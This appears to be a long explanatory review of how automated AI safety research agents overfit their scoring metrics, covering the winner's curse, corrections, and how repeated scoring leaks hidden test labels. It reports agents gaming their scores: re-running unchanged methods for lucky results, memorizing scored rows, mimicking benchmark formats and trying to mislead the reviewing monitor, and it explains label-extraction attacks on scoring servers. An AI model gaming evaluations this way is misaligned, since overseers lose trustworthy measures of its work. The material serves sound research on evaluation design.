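# Held-out models, attacks and tasks as protection against overfitting safety research metrics

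## How automated safety research is scored, and what can be held out

Automated safety research uses AI agents to search for methods that make AI models safer, such as a training recipe that makes a chatbot less inclined to deceive its users. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes a method, runs the experiment, reads the score and revises the method. Because a program calculates the score, this cycle can repeat hundreds of times without a person involved. The method with the highest score is usually the one reported, but that score can overstate how well the method works. Evaluators therefore keep some test questions, datasets, models or kinds of attack out of the search and score the winning method on them afterwards.

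Several groups ran searches of this kind in 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. In two studies from Anthropic, agents did more of the research themselves.

### The search loop

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model takes the place of the human and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A larger model learns from those labels, and a good method gets it to outperform the small model.

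In each iteration, an agent picks an idea, such as discarding the labels the teacher was least confident about. It writes the code and trains the strong model, which takes under two hours. It then sends the model's predictions on the test examples to a remote server, which holds the true labels and returns a score. The agent compares that score with earlier ones, decides what to change and starts again. Nine agents did this in parallel, sharing their findings and code, with no limit on submissions. They logged a total of 800 hours in five days, at about $22 per agent-hour. Nearly every submission was an adaptive query, meaning that its content depended on earlier scores.

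The server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). Calculating it requires the accuracy of three models: the weak teacher, the strong student trained on the teacher's labels, and the same strong model trained on true labels, which sets the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

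If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. Each percentage point of student accuracy then changes the PGR by 0.05. With a ceiling of 64%, each point would change it by 0.25, so the same measurement noise would move the PGR five times as far.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a more regimented loop on ten known faults of AI models. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). Five agents work on one fault at a time. Each reads a shared literature survey and a leaderboard, then writes a short paper on its next method, which the system freezes before any results come in. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects it if, for example, it uses benchmark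 data. Each training run gets about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scores the trained model and returns the result to the agent. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The score in this loop is the safety headroom closed, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that a method covers:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

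A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.70 has closed 0.30/0.60, or half, of its headroom. The agents maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.27, compared with an ordinary average of 0.33, and a single benchmark at or below its baseline makes the score zero. To catch damage to general ability, the evaluator also applies a capability gate, which rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lies wholly below the untrained model's.

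### An old statistical problem, made cheaper

Statisticians knew about the problem with such loops long before agents ran them. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains it with Freedman's paradox. An analyst who wants to predict blood pressure from hundreds of food variables keeps those that correlate with it, fits a model to them, and runs a standard significance test. The test ignores the discarded variables, so the result can look convincing even when none of the foods has a real relationship to blood pressure. Machine learning contests have the same weakness. A score on hidden data estimates a model's true performance only while the model is independent of that data, and it stops being independent once a team changes it because of an earlier score.

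Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state this for research agents. At each step the agent trains a model and asks for feedback from a validation set, and after *T* such queries it reports its best model, ĥ. The quantity to worry about is

$$R(\hat h) - \hat R(\hat h),$$

the model's true error minus its error on the reused set. For a model fixed in advance the difference averages zero. After many adaptive queries it can be large.

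*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle contests in which people had repeatedly queried a public ranking, and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. Agents, however, make each further attempt quicker and cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fit 100 statistical models to a social science or health dataset and reported one. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Agents primed with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and still did so on one dataset after the researchers had shuffled it to remove any real relationship. Yet 137 of the 160 reports passed a review for major methodological errors. These were data analyses, not safety experiments, but both involve trying many things and reporting one, and a reader of the final report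 cannot see how many attempts were made.

Evaluators also can't rely on agents to avoid selecting favorable results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes tests in which leading agents refused to do this in one setting but did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another.

### Development, selection and final test sets

The development set is the data, models, attacks and tasks on which agents receive scores during the search. Material with hidden labels still belongs to this set if agents receive scores on it, because each score reveals some information about the labels. A selection set stays hidden during the search and is used afterwards to choose which method to report. A final test set has influenced neither the search nor the choice of method.

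AIRA2, a research agent from Meta that enters data science contests, uses 80% of the labeled data for training, a separate 10% to score candidates during the search and the remaining 10% to pick the winner after the search ends (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026, *AIRA2*). Neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives the score on the contest's test data.

In other papers, a set's name is a poor guide to its kind, which depends on how the set is used. Wen and colleagues report PGR on "held-out test" data, but their agents received scores on it without limit, so it was a development set. They write that "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD, or out-of-distribution, data comes from another source). Arbor, the system that Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, also has a "held-out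 test" evaluator. During the search, Arbor adopts a new version of its work only if that version improves the held-out score, which makes the evaluator a selection set at best. Later experiments build on the adopted versions, so a little information from the evaluator also reaches the search.

The same material can be a final test for one claim and a selection set for another. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents. This benchmark was a final test of the claim that the leaderboard's top method beats the untrained model, because nobody had used it to pick that method. The researchers then used it to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. As they point out, that made it a selection set for their later claims about the chosen method. The final test for those claims was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke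 the bad behavior and a judge model grades the conversation.

### What evaluators can hold out

The held-out tests closest to the development set use new examples from the same source. Jin and colleagues let Arbor work with 50 questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and scored it on 300 others. Where the result depended on chance in training, they held out two random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices.

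A more distant held-out test uses a different dataset for the same behavior. The web version of the Anthropic study of ten faults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists the hidden benchmark for each fault. For hallucination, defined here as making claims that a given source does not support, the hidden benchmark was SummEdits, which tests whether summaries agree with their documents. Evaluators can also change the task format. For prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes, the hidden benchmark used attacks in a setting where the model has tools.

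The natural unit to hold out in jailbreak research is the attack family, a group of attacks that share a mechanism. The agents' benchmarks modified harmful requests by adding an optimized suffix or a role-play persona, or by rewording them. The hidden benchmark, StrongREJECT, used a different attack family and a different grading scheme.

A method may also work only on the model the agents used to find it. Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. While developing methods, Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4, the largest model in their study, and about half of their language tasks. PGR is measured on a pair of models, a teacher and a student, so holding out GPT-4 also held out every pair that contained it. Wen and colleagues' agents searched for methods on a single pair.

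Of these units, whole tasks differ most from what the search used. Wen and colleagues ran the search on chat preferences, where the model judges which of two replies is better, and held out mathematics and coding. They carried over two methods, of which one worked on both tasks and the other failed on code. An evaluator can score the same trained model on new examples, but a new model or task requires running the method again, so it tests the method itself.

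### Four parts of the gap

The held-out gap is a method's development score minus its score on held-out material, on the same scale. Nobody can directly measure the underlying difference between the reported score and the method's real worth. That difference has four parts.

Luck in selection comes from taking the highest of many noisy scores, and it would arise even if all the methods were fixed before any were scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own figures, each the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of their agents tried to exploit it. One resubmitted an unchanged method because "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Adaptation to the development set requires feedback, because it happens when later methods are fitted to what earlier scores revealed. Change of distribution means that the models, attacks or tasks met in use differ from those in the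 development set. The last part is a metric that measures the wrong thing.

This split extends one by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks and scored existing models on the new images. They wrote the difference in error as

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

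*S* is the old test set and *S′* the new one, and *D* and *D′* are the populations of images they were drawn from. The three terms are the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. The generalization gap is only the sampling error of the new test set, about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues' adaptivity gap includes both luck in selection and adaptation itself. The split into four separates those two, treats sampling error as uncertainty about the held-out score, and adds the faulty metric, for which they have no term.

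Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the distribution gap, because the models' ranking barely changed and the later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost less accuracy than the early ones.

Different held-out material exposes different kinds of overfitting. The material in each row of the table differs from the development set in only one way.

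| Held out | Luck in selection | Adaptation | Change of distribution | Wrong metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Luck of the training run | No | No | No |
| Examples from the same source | Yes | To particular examples | No | No |
| Dataset or task format | Yes | To examples and their source | To that dataset or format | Only with a new scorer |
| Attack family | In part | To the development attacks | To those attacks | Only with a new scorer |
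| Model or model pair | Luck of the training run | To quirks of the development models | To those models | No |
| Whole task | Yes | Yes | To that task | Only with a new scorer |

New examples are enough to catch the crudest overfitting, such as memorization. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an agent that memorized the rows it was scored on. The literal memorization stopped once the instructions disclosed that there was a held-out split. But new examples from the same source share that source's peculiarities. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents wrote prediction programs from data on flights in 2006. A larger model's programs scored 0.0091 better than a smaller model's on held-out flights from that year, but only 0.0027 better on flights from 2007.

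A held-out model is more informative when evaluators score it throughout the search and hide the results from the agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) did this with an agent that searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. The agent tuned its methods on six models. Over 34 candidates, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, held-out model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The gap between the two errors was already 1.47 points at the start, which suggests that the seventh model was harder to predict. The search widened the gap to 3.99 points. Both gaps are imprecise because only one model was held out.

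When held-out material is distant from the development set, a drop in score combines the effects of luck and adaptation with the effect of the change in distribution. Suppose a method closes 0.80 of the headroom on the development set and 0.45 on a new dataset. The drop of 0.35 could be mostly luck or mostly the change in distribution. If the method closes 0.65 on fresh examples from the original source, then about 0.15 of the drop is due to luck and adaptation and about 0.20 to the new dataset, give or take sampling error.

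A faulty metric can produce no gap between scores on the original data and scores on held-out data. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Wang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric. That beats five of the 21 real models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Answering "unsafe" every time would score about the same on new records with the same mix of safe and unsafe cases. A different kind of scorer may expose this strategy, which is one reason to follow benchmarks with an audit like Petri, but the audit's grades are also a proxy for what people care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI cannot be measured directly, in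 which case every available scorer is a proxy.

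## Why the best of many methods looks better than it is

If an agent scores 100 training methods that are all equally good, their scores will still differ, because each score depends on which questions happen to be in the test set, on the random seed of the training run and, where an AI model does the grading, on that grader's inconsistencies. The top-ranked method is the luckiest, so its score overstates its quality. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it appears even when each score on its own is unbiased, meaning right on average.

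### How large the bias is

A measured score is a method's true quality plus noise. Let the noise be normal, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If *k* methods have the same true quality, the winner's score is too high by the largest of *k* noise terms. On average that is $s\,m_k$, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of *k* independent standard normal variables:

$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

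Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. The integral is about 1.5 for 10 methods, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. It grows slowly, so a search over 30 methods has nearly two-thirds of the bias of a search over 1,000.

Real methods differ in quality. Suppose their true quality is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation *t*. The scores then have variance $s^2+t^2$, and the winner's expected score is $\mu + m_k\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. Noise accounts, on average, for a share $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ of any score's distance from μ. Multiplying that share by the winner's expected lead over the average gives

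$$\text{winner's bias} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\,m_k .$$

The rest of the lead, $m_k\,t^2/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, is real. Noise makes up half of the winner's lead if *t* equals *s*, but only a tenth if *t* is three times *s*.

Smith and Winkler simulated a smaller case with three options and noise of standard deviation 1. When the options were equally good, the true value of the chosen one was on average 0.85 below its estimate. The shortfall was 0.54 when the true values were one unit apart and 0.21 when they were two units apart, even though the simulation picked the best option 92% of the time in that last case. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had given 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases.

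The curse is therefore worst when candidates are similar, and agents tend to produce similar candidates. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten faults, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers also used Petri, which grades bad behavior from 1 (safest) to 10, to audit methods from different parts of two leaderboards. For deception, the grade fell from 8.1 near the bottom of the leaderboard to 5.4 near the middle, but was 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, the grades were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Luck at the top of the ranking would produce this pattern, but so would real benchmark gains that do not carry over to audits. With four methods per fault, Chen and colleagues could not rule out slow improvement either.

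### A worked example

Consider 150 methods, each with a true accuracy of 0.7, scored on 200 test items. These numbers resemble those in Chen and colleagues' study, where a benchmark had around 200 items on average. The standard error of one score is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. For 150 methods $m_k$ is 2.65, so if the noise is independent, the winner looks about 8.6 points too good. Its expected score is 78.6%, although nothing in the search is better than 70%.

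| Methods scored | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Winner's bias, in points | Chance that the usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 8.6 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 | Under 0.1% |

The last column shows why an ordinary error bar does not help. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) makes the general point that an interval valid for a method named in advance loses its stated coverage when researchers use the same data to choose the method.

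In practice all 150 methods answer the same 200 questions, so the noise in their scores is correlated. Suppose every method always gets half of the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the others. True accuracy is still 70%, but only the harder questions can distinguish the methods. If the test set contains too many easy questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. The noise that affects the ranking is then 2.4 points instead of 3.2, and the winner's bias falls from 8.6 points to 6.5. In general, if the noise in any two scores has correlation ρ, the bias for equally good methods is $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be 3.8 points. The error shared by all the scores remains. It averages zero over many possible test sets, but the one in use may make every method look better than it is.

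The bias also affects comparisons between groups of different sizes. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method for each fault with the best idea from experienced human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas across seven faults, about four per fault. If all the methods were equally good and equally noisy, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard errors on average. Each human idea was also trained with three seeds, which reduced the noise that could inflate its score. Chen and colleagues call their own figure "biased upwards" and do not treat the comparison as a direct one, partly because the humans could not revise their ideas.

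Luck can also help a method through a pass or fail check. In a separate week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected any trained model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original did. Twelve models that failed this check had higher safety scores than the eventual winner, which passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When a model can easily look safer by refusing more, the top-scoring model that passes is likely to be one whose refusal rate the evaluator happened to underestimate.

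### When the search picks a worse method

Noise can inflate the winning method's score and, more seriously, make a search abandon a good method for a worse one. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with small classifiers. They used a program to tune the classifiers' settings to minimize cross-validation error, which is measured by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They ran the tuning on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, and could calculate the true error because they had generated the data. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, while the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

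Flexible methods were more vulnerable to overfitting the tuning criterion. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all its input features with a version that had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version had significantly higher test error on most of 13 standard datasets, even though it can reproduce the simple version exactly and so could never do worse with ideal settings. On the *heart* dataset, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Automated researchers have far more freedom than either classifier, since they can change the data, the training objective and the code.

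Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. A constant bias shifts every candidate's score equally and so doesn't change the ranking, whereas noise reorders the candidates.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens when programs tune hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They follow the setting with the best validation score so far, $\lambda^*_t$, and define overtuning as

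$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

where "test" is the true error. This is the accuracy lost by moving on from an earlier leader that was really better. A large held-out gap does not imply overtuning, because validation scores can be too optimistic and still rank the candidates correctly.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed runs from seven published collections. Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved true performance, about 60% showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a setting worse than the one it started from. Overtuning varied widely across the collections, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others.

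Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 random searches, each over 500 settings, to find what made overtuning more likely. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. Repeated cross-validation cut them by almost 40% compared with a single validation split. Longer searches overtuned more often, although the effect leveled off. The researchers also studied Bayesian optimization, which, like an agent, uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. It overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when it did. They suggest that its statistical model of the scores smooths out some of the noise. An agent might gain the same advantage if it treats surprising scores with suspicion, but not if it pursues every new high score.

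### How agents exploit noise

Some agents deliberately collect lucky scores. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. If later models repeat the earlier model's lucky answers to particular test questions, the luck can accumulate over generations.

A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better, or one that just happens to suit the test questions. A developer who plans to deploy that exact model benefits in the first case. But neither kind of luck makes the method better, because anyone who applies the method again will draw a new seed. A method can legitimately use many seeds to average out this luck. One of the best methods in Wen and colleagues' study, with a PGR of 0.93, does this by training 16 models from different seeds and combining their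 predictions.

Chen and colleagues searched their agents' logs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a higher score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only the re-runs worked, and one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

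The agent that compared scoring to a lottery also called replication "the rational move", which is true for an agent that wants a high score. If the noise from training has a standard deviation of 2 points, running one method ten times raises its expected best score by 3.1 points without improving the method. Banning identical re-runs helps only a little, because an agent can change the learning rate slightly and get almost the same benefit from running the method again. Agents that never try to cheat still produce a winner's curse, because the number of lucky scores to expect from 150 attempts doesn't depend on the agents' intentions.

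### What the corrections cost and assume

The simplest correction is to score the winner again on new test items. If the claim is about the method rather than one trained model, the evaluator should also retrain it with a new seed. This requires one training run and a supply of unused, labeled items. It assumes that the new items come from the same source as the old ones and that nobody used them to choose the winner. Rescoring removes the bias but not the sampling error, so with 200 new items, the 95% interval in the worked example is still 6.4 points either way, and halving it takes 800 items. If the evaluator rescores three equally good finalists and reports the highest result, that reintroduces a bias of up to 2.7 points, which is one reason to fix the rules of a final test in advance.

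Reserving items also leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a separate selection set led to worse choices for this reason.

A fresh score evaluates one winner, but it is weak evidence of how well the search would do if someone ran it again. To measure the search itself, Cawley and Talbot recommend repeating the whole selection process inside every split of the data. When they instead chose the settings once, using all the data, the estimated error was too low by up to 1.2 points. This bias was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms, even though only two settings had been tuned. Repeating a search run by agents is expensive. Wen and colleagues' search cost about $18,000, so ten repetitions would cost about $180,000. Without repetitions, however, comparisons between searches are weak. Chen and colleagues' best sycophancy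 method closed 23.3% of the safety headroom when agents could read each other's results and 17.1% when they could not, but repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than those 6.2 points.

Running each method with several seeds reduces noise before the best method is selected. Averaging *n* training runs per method divides the training noise by $\sqrt{n}$ but does not reduce the noise from the choice of test items. It also requires either *n* times as much computing or fewer methods. Testing fewer methods can give a better result. Suppose an evaluator has enough computing for 150 training runs, all the noise comes from training, and true quality has the same standard deviation, *s*, as the noise in a single run. If the evaluator scores 150 methods once each, the winner is on average 1.87*s* better than a typical method, and its score is inflated by another 1.87*s*. If the evaluator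 scores 50 methods three times each, the winner is 1.95*s* better and its score is inflated by only 0.65*s*. This calculation ignores whatever the agents would have learned from the extra 100 attempts. A compromise that takes less computing is to run extra seeds for only the leading methods and base the reported score on those new runs alone.

Shrinkage needs no new experiments. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments that pull each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. In the normal model above, the adjusted estimate is

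$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\,(X-\mu),$$

where *X* is the measured score. An evaluator can estimate $t^2$ by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of all the scores. If 150 scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 3.2 points of that is noise, the multiplier is 0.58. A winning score of 0.83 then shrinks to about 0.775. The evaluator needs the scores of every method the agents tried, including the failures, and has to assume that they come from one roughly normal population. Agents' scores often don't, since early attempts may fail completely and later ones cluster around a single approach. A true breakthrough would also shrink, because the formula treats it as a lucky member of the crowd.

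*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's score without assumptions about how true quality varies. The correction accounts for the fact that a method is selected only if its score beats all the others. When the noise is independent, the winner's score follows a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true quality that would make the observed score the median of that curve. In the worked example, a winner that leads by 10 points needs almost no correction, one that leads by 3.2 points loses about 1 point, and one that leads by 1 point loses about 6.5. Narrow leads are typical, because the expected gap between the top two of 150 equally good methods is only about 1 point.

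After a near tie, the matching confidence interval can become extremely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which combines it with an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For 150 methods, a simple version of that wide interval extends 11.6 points either way, compared with 6.4 for a single method chosen in advance. The hybrid has a weaker guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that its coverage holds on average over the possible winners, not for each particular winner.

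These calculations take very little compute, and Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2023) provide code. They require estimates that are jointly normal, and the evaluator has to know how the errors of different methods vary together. The evaluator can work this out for test items from the results on individual questions, but needs repeated training runs to work it out for seeds. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals that can be computed from a limit on each method's error when the correlations are unknown. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the choice of winner, which shortens the intervals while keeping the choice nearly as good. The field has not settled on a standard. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that a decision-maker might want to estimate and finds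 that for many situations nobody has identified an optimal method.

The standard forms of shrinkage and these intervals also assume that the list of methods was fixed before scoring began, so they do not correct for an automated researcher's adaptation to earlier scores. A fresh score on unused items does correct for this adaptation.

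## How repeated scoring leaks the hidden set

Agents use every score they receive during a search, and those scores can reveal the labels even when the labels are hidden. Suppose an agent submits answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the server reports 612 correct. The agent changes its answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises to 613, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 611, the old one was. Each further submission reveals another label, so after about 1,000 submissions the agent can get a perfect score without learning anything about the task. Research agents have done this in practice. The method works on any server that accepts predictions and returns a precise score, including one that returns PGR.

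Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when people or programs choose each analysis based on earlier results from the same data. Its theorems bound how far a score on *n* reused items can differ from the true score after *k* queries.

### Random guesses that add up to a high score

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gains more from its first few hundred queries than reading off one label at a time. The attacker submits *k* random lists of labels, keeps the lists that got at least half of the items right, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. The attack is stronger if the attacker also keeps the lists that scored below half, after reversing all their labels, which turns a score of 48% into 52%.

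A random list gets half of the items right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items. After the reversals, every list scores at least 50%, and its average lead over 50% is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8$ standard deviations, the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. Each list is therefore right about any given item with probability

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

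That is barely better than a coin toss, but the *k* votes on an item are independent, so the small leads add up. The expected number of correct votes exceeds half by $0.4k/\sqrt n$, and the standard deviation of that number is about $\sqrt k/2$. The majority is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,k/\sqrt n}{\sqrt k/2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right).$$

Suppose someone submits 500 lists of random guesses for 1,000 hidden yes/no items, reverses every list that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each item. The resulting answers are about 71% accurate on those items. If the low-scoring lists are dropped instead of reversed, half of the votes are missing and the accuracy is about 65%. On new items the lists are still random guesses, so the accuracy is 50%.

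The table compares voting with two other ways of using the same number of queries. All three have a true accuracy of 50%.

| Queries on 1,000 items | Report the best random list | Read off one label at a time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 100% | 78.8% |

Reporting the best list produces only the winner's curse, which hardly grows after the first hundred queries. The values in the other two columns keep rising because the attacker uses the information in every score, including the bad ones.

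Voting takes very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all the random lists in advance and only the final submission depends on the scores. Blum and Hardt's proof also allows each score to be off by $1/\sqrt n$, or 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 items, so rounding scores to the nearest percent does not prevent the attack.

An honest agent can do something similar by accident. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles selective ensembling, in which a developer combines the predictions of models that scored well. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a version of Freedman's paradox with a held-out set. Their analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. She kept the variables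 that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

### How large the error can get

If an evaluator fixes all *k* methods before anyone sees a score, the standard bound is

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\;\le\;2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

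Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$, an error of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With 500 methods and 1,000 items, this error is 7 points. The bound assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest, that each item's score lies between 0 and 1, and that no method depends on the items.

Adaptive queries violate the last assumption, so the argument has to cover every method the agent might have submitted if the scores had come out differently. An exact score on *n* items can take *n* + 1 values, so Mania and colleagues count up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible submissions over *k* rounds. Replacing *k* with that number turns $\log k$ into roughly $k\log n$, and the error bound grows to about $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring the logarithm. The voting attack achieves an error of this order, so no better guarantee is possible for exact scores. With 500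 queries on 1,000 items, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) proved that adding random noise to each score makes the number of items needed grow roughly with $\sqrt k$ instead of *k*. The sharper analysis in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{\sqrt k/n}$. The proofs rely on differential privacy, a standard for protecting people whose records are in a database. An algorithm meets this standard if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. Here the hidden items are the records, and anything an agent computes from the noisy scores meets the same standard. The agent's final method therefore can't depend much on any single item, which keeps its score on the hidden set close to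 its true score.

The amount of noise needed depends on the attack. On 1,000 items, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, an agent that already knows its starting score would have to repeat the query about 400 times to read one label with 98% confidence. The same noise does little against voting, which uses only whether each list scores above or below 50%, and 500 queries still reach 68%. Noise of 5 points cuts this to 57%, but it would also hide most of the real differences between methods.

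No efficient algorithm can do much better than adding noise. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on about $n^3$ adaptive queries. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to the order of $n^2$, which is about what noise already achieves.

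Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which *n* items the server drew from it. In Hardt and Ullman's version, she asks roughly $n^2$ questions built from fingerprinting codes, a technique for tracing a pirated film or program back to the buyers who combined their copies. The answers reveal one of the hidden items. She leaves that item out of her later questions and repeats this until she has found nearly all of the items. She can then easily ask a question on which the server's sample is unrepresentative. With Steinke and Ullman's codes, she recovers the sample using about $n^2$ questions in total.

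The analyst also encrypts her questions so that the server can't learn about the rest of the population from them. The results therefore assume that secure encryption is possible and that the server has realistic computing power. They also require data with many features, since a large enough sample of simple data would cover every possible case. Chen and colleagues' agents scored about 150 methods per fault, far below the $n^2$ limit of a million queries for a hidden set of 1,000 items. But the results do rule out a practical server that answers every question accurately for as long as an adversary keeps asking.

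### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Two algorithms from 2015 avoid the problem by revealing less information about the hidden set. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, uses an open set that the agent can study freely and a hidden set from the same source.

1. The agent submits a method, and the server scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little noise, the server returns the open score. The agent learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
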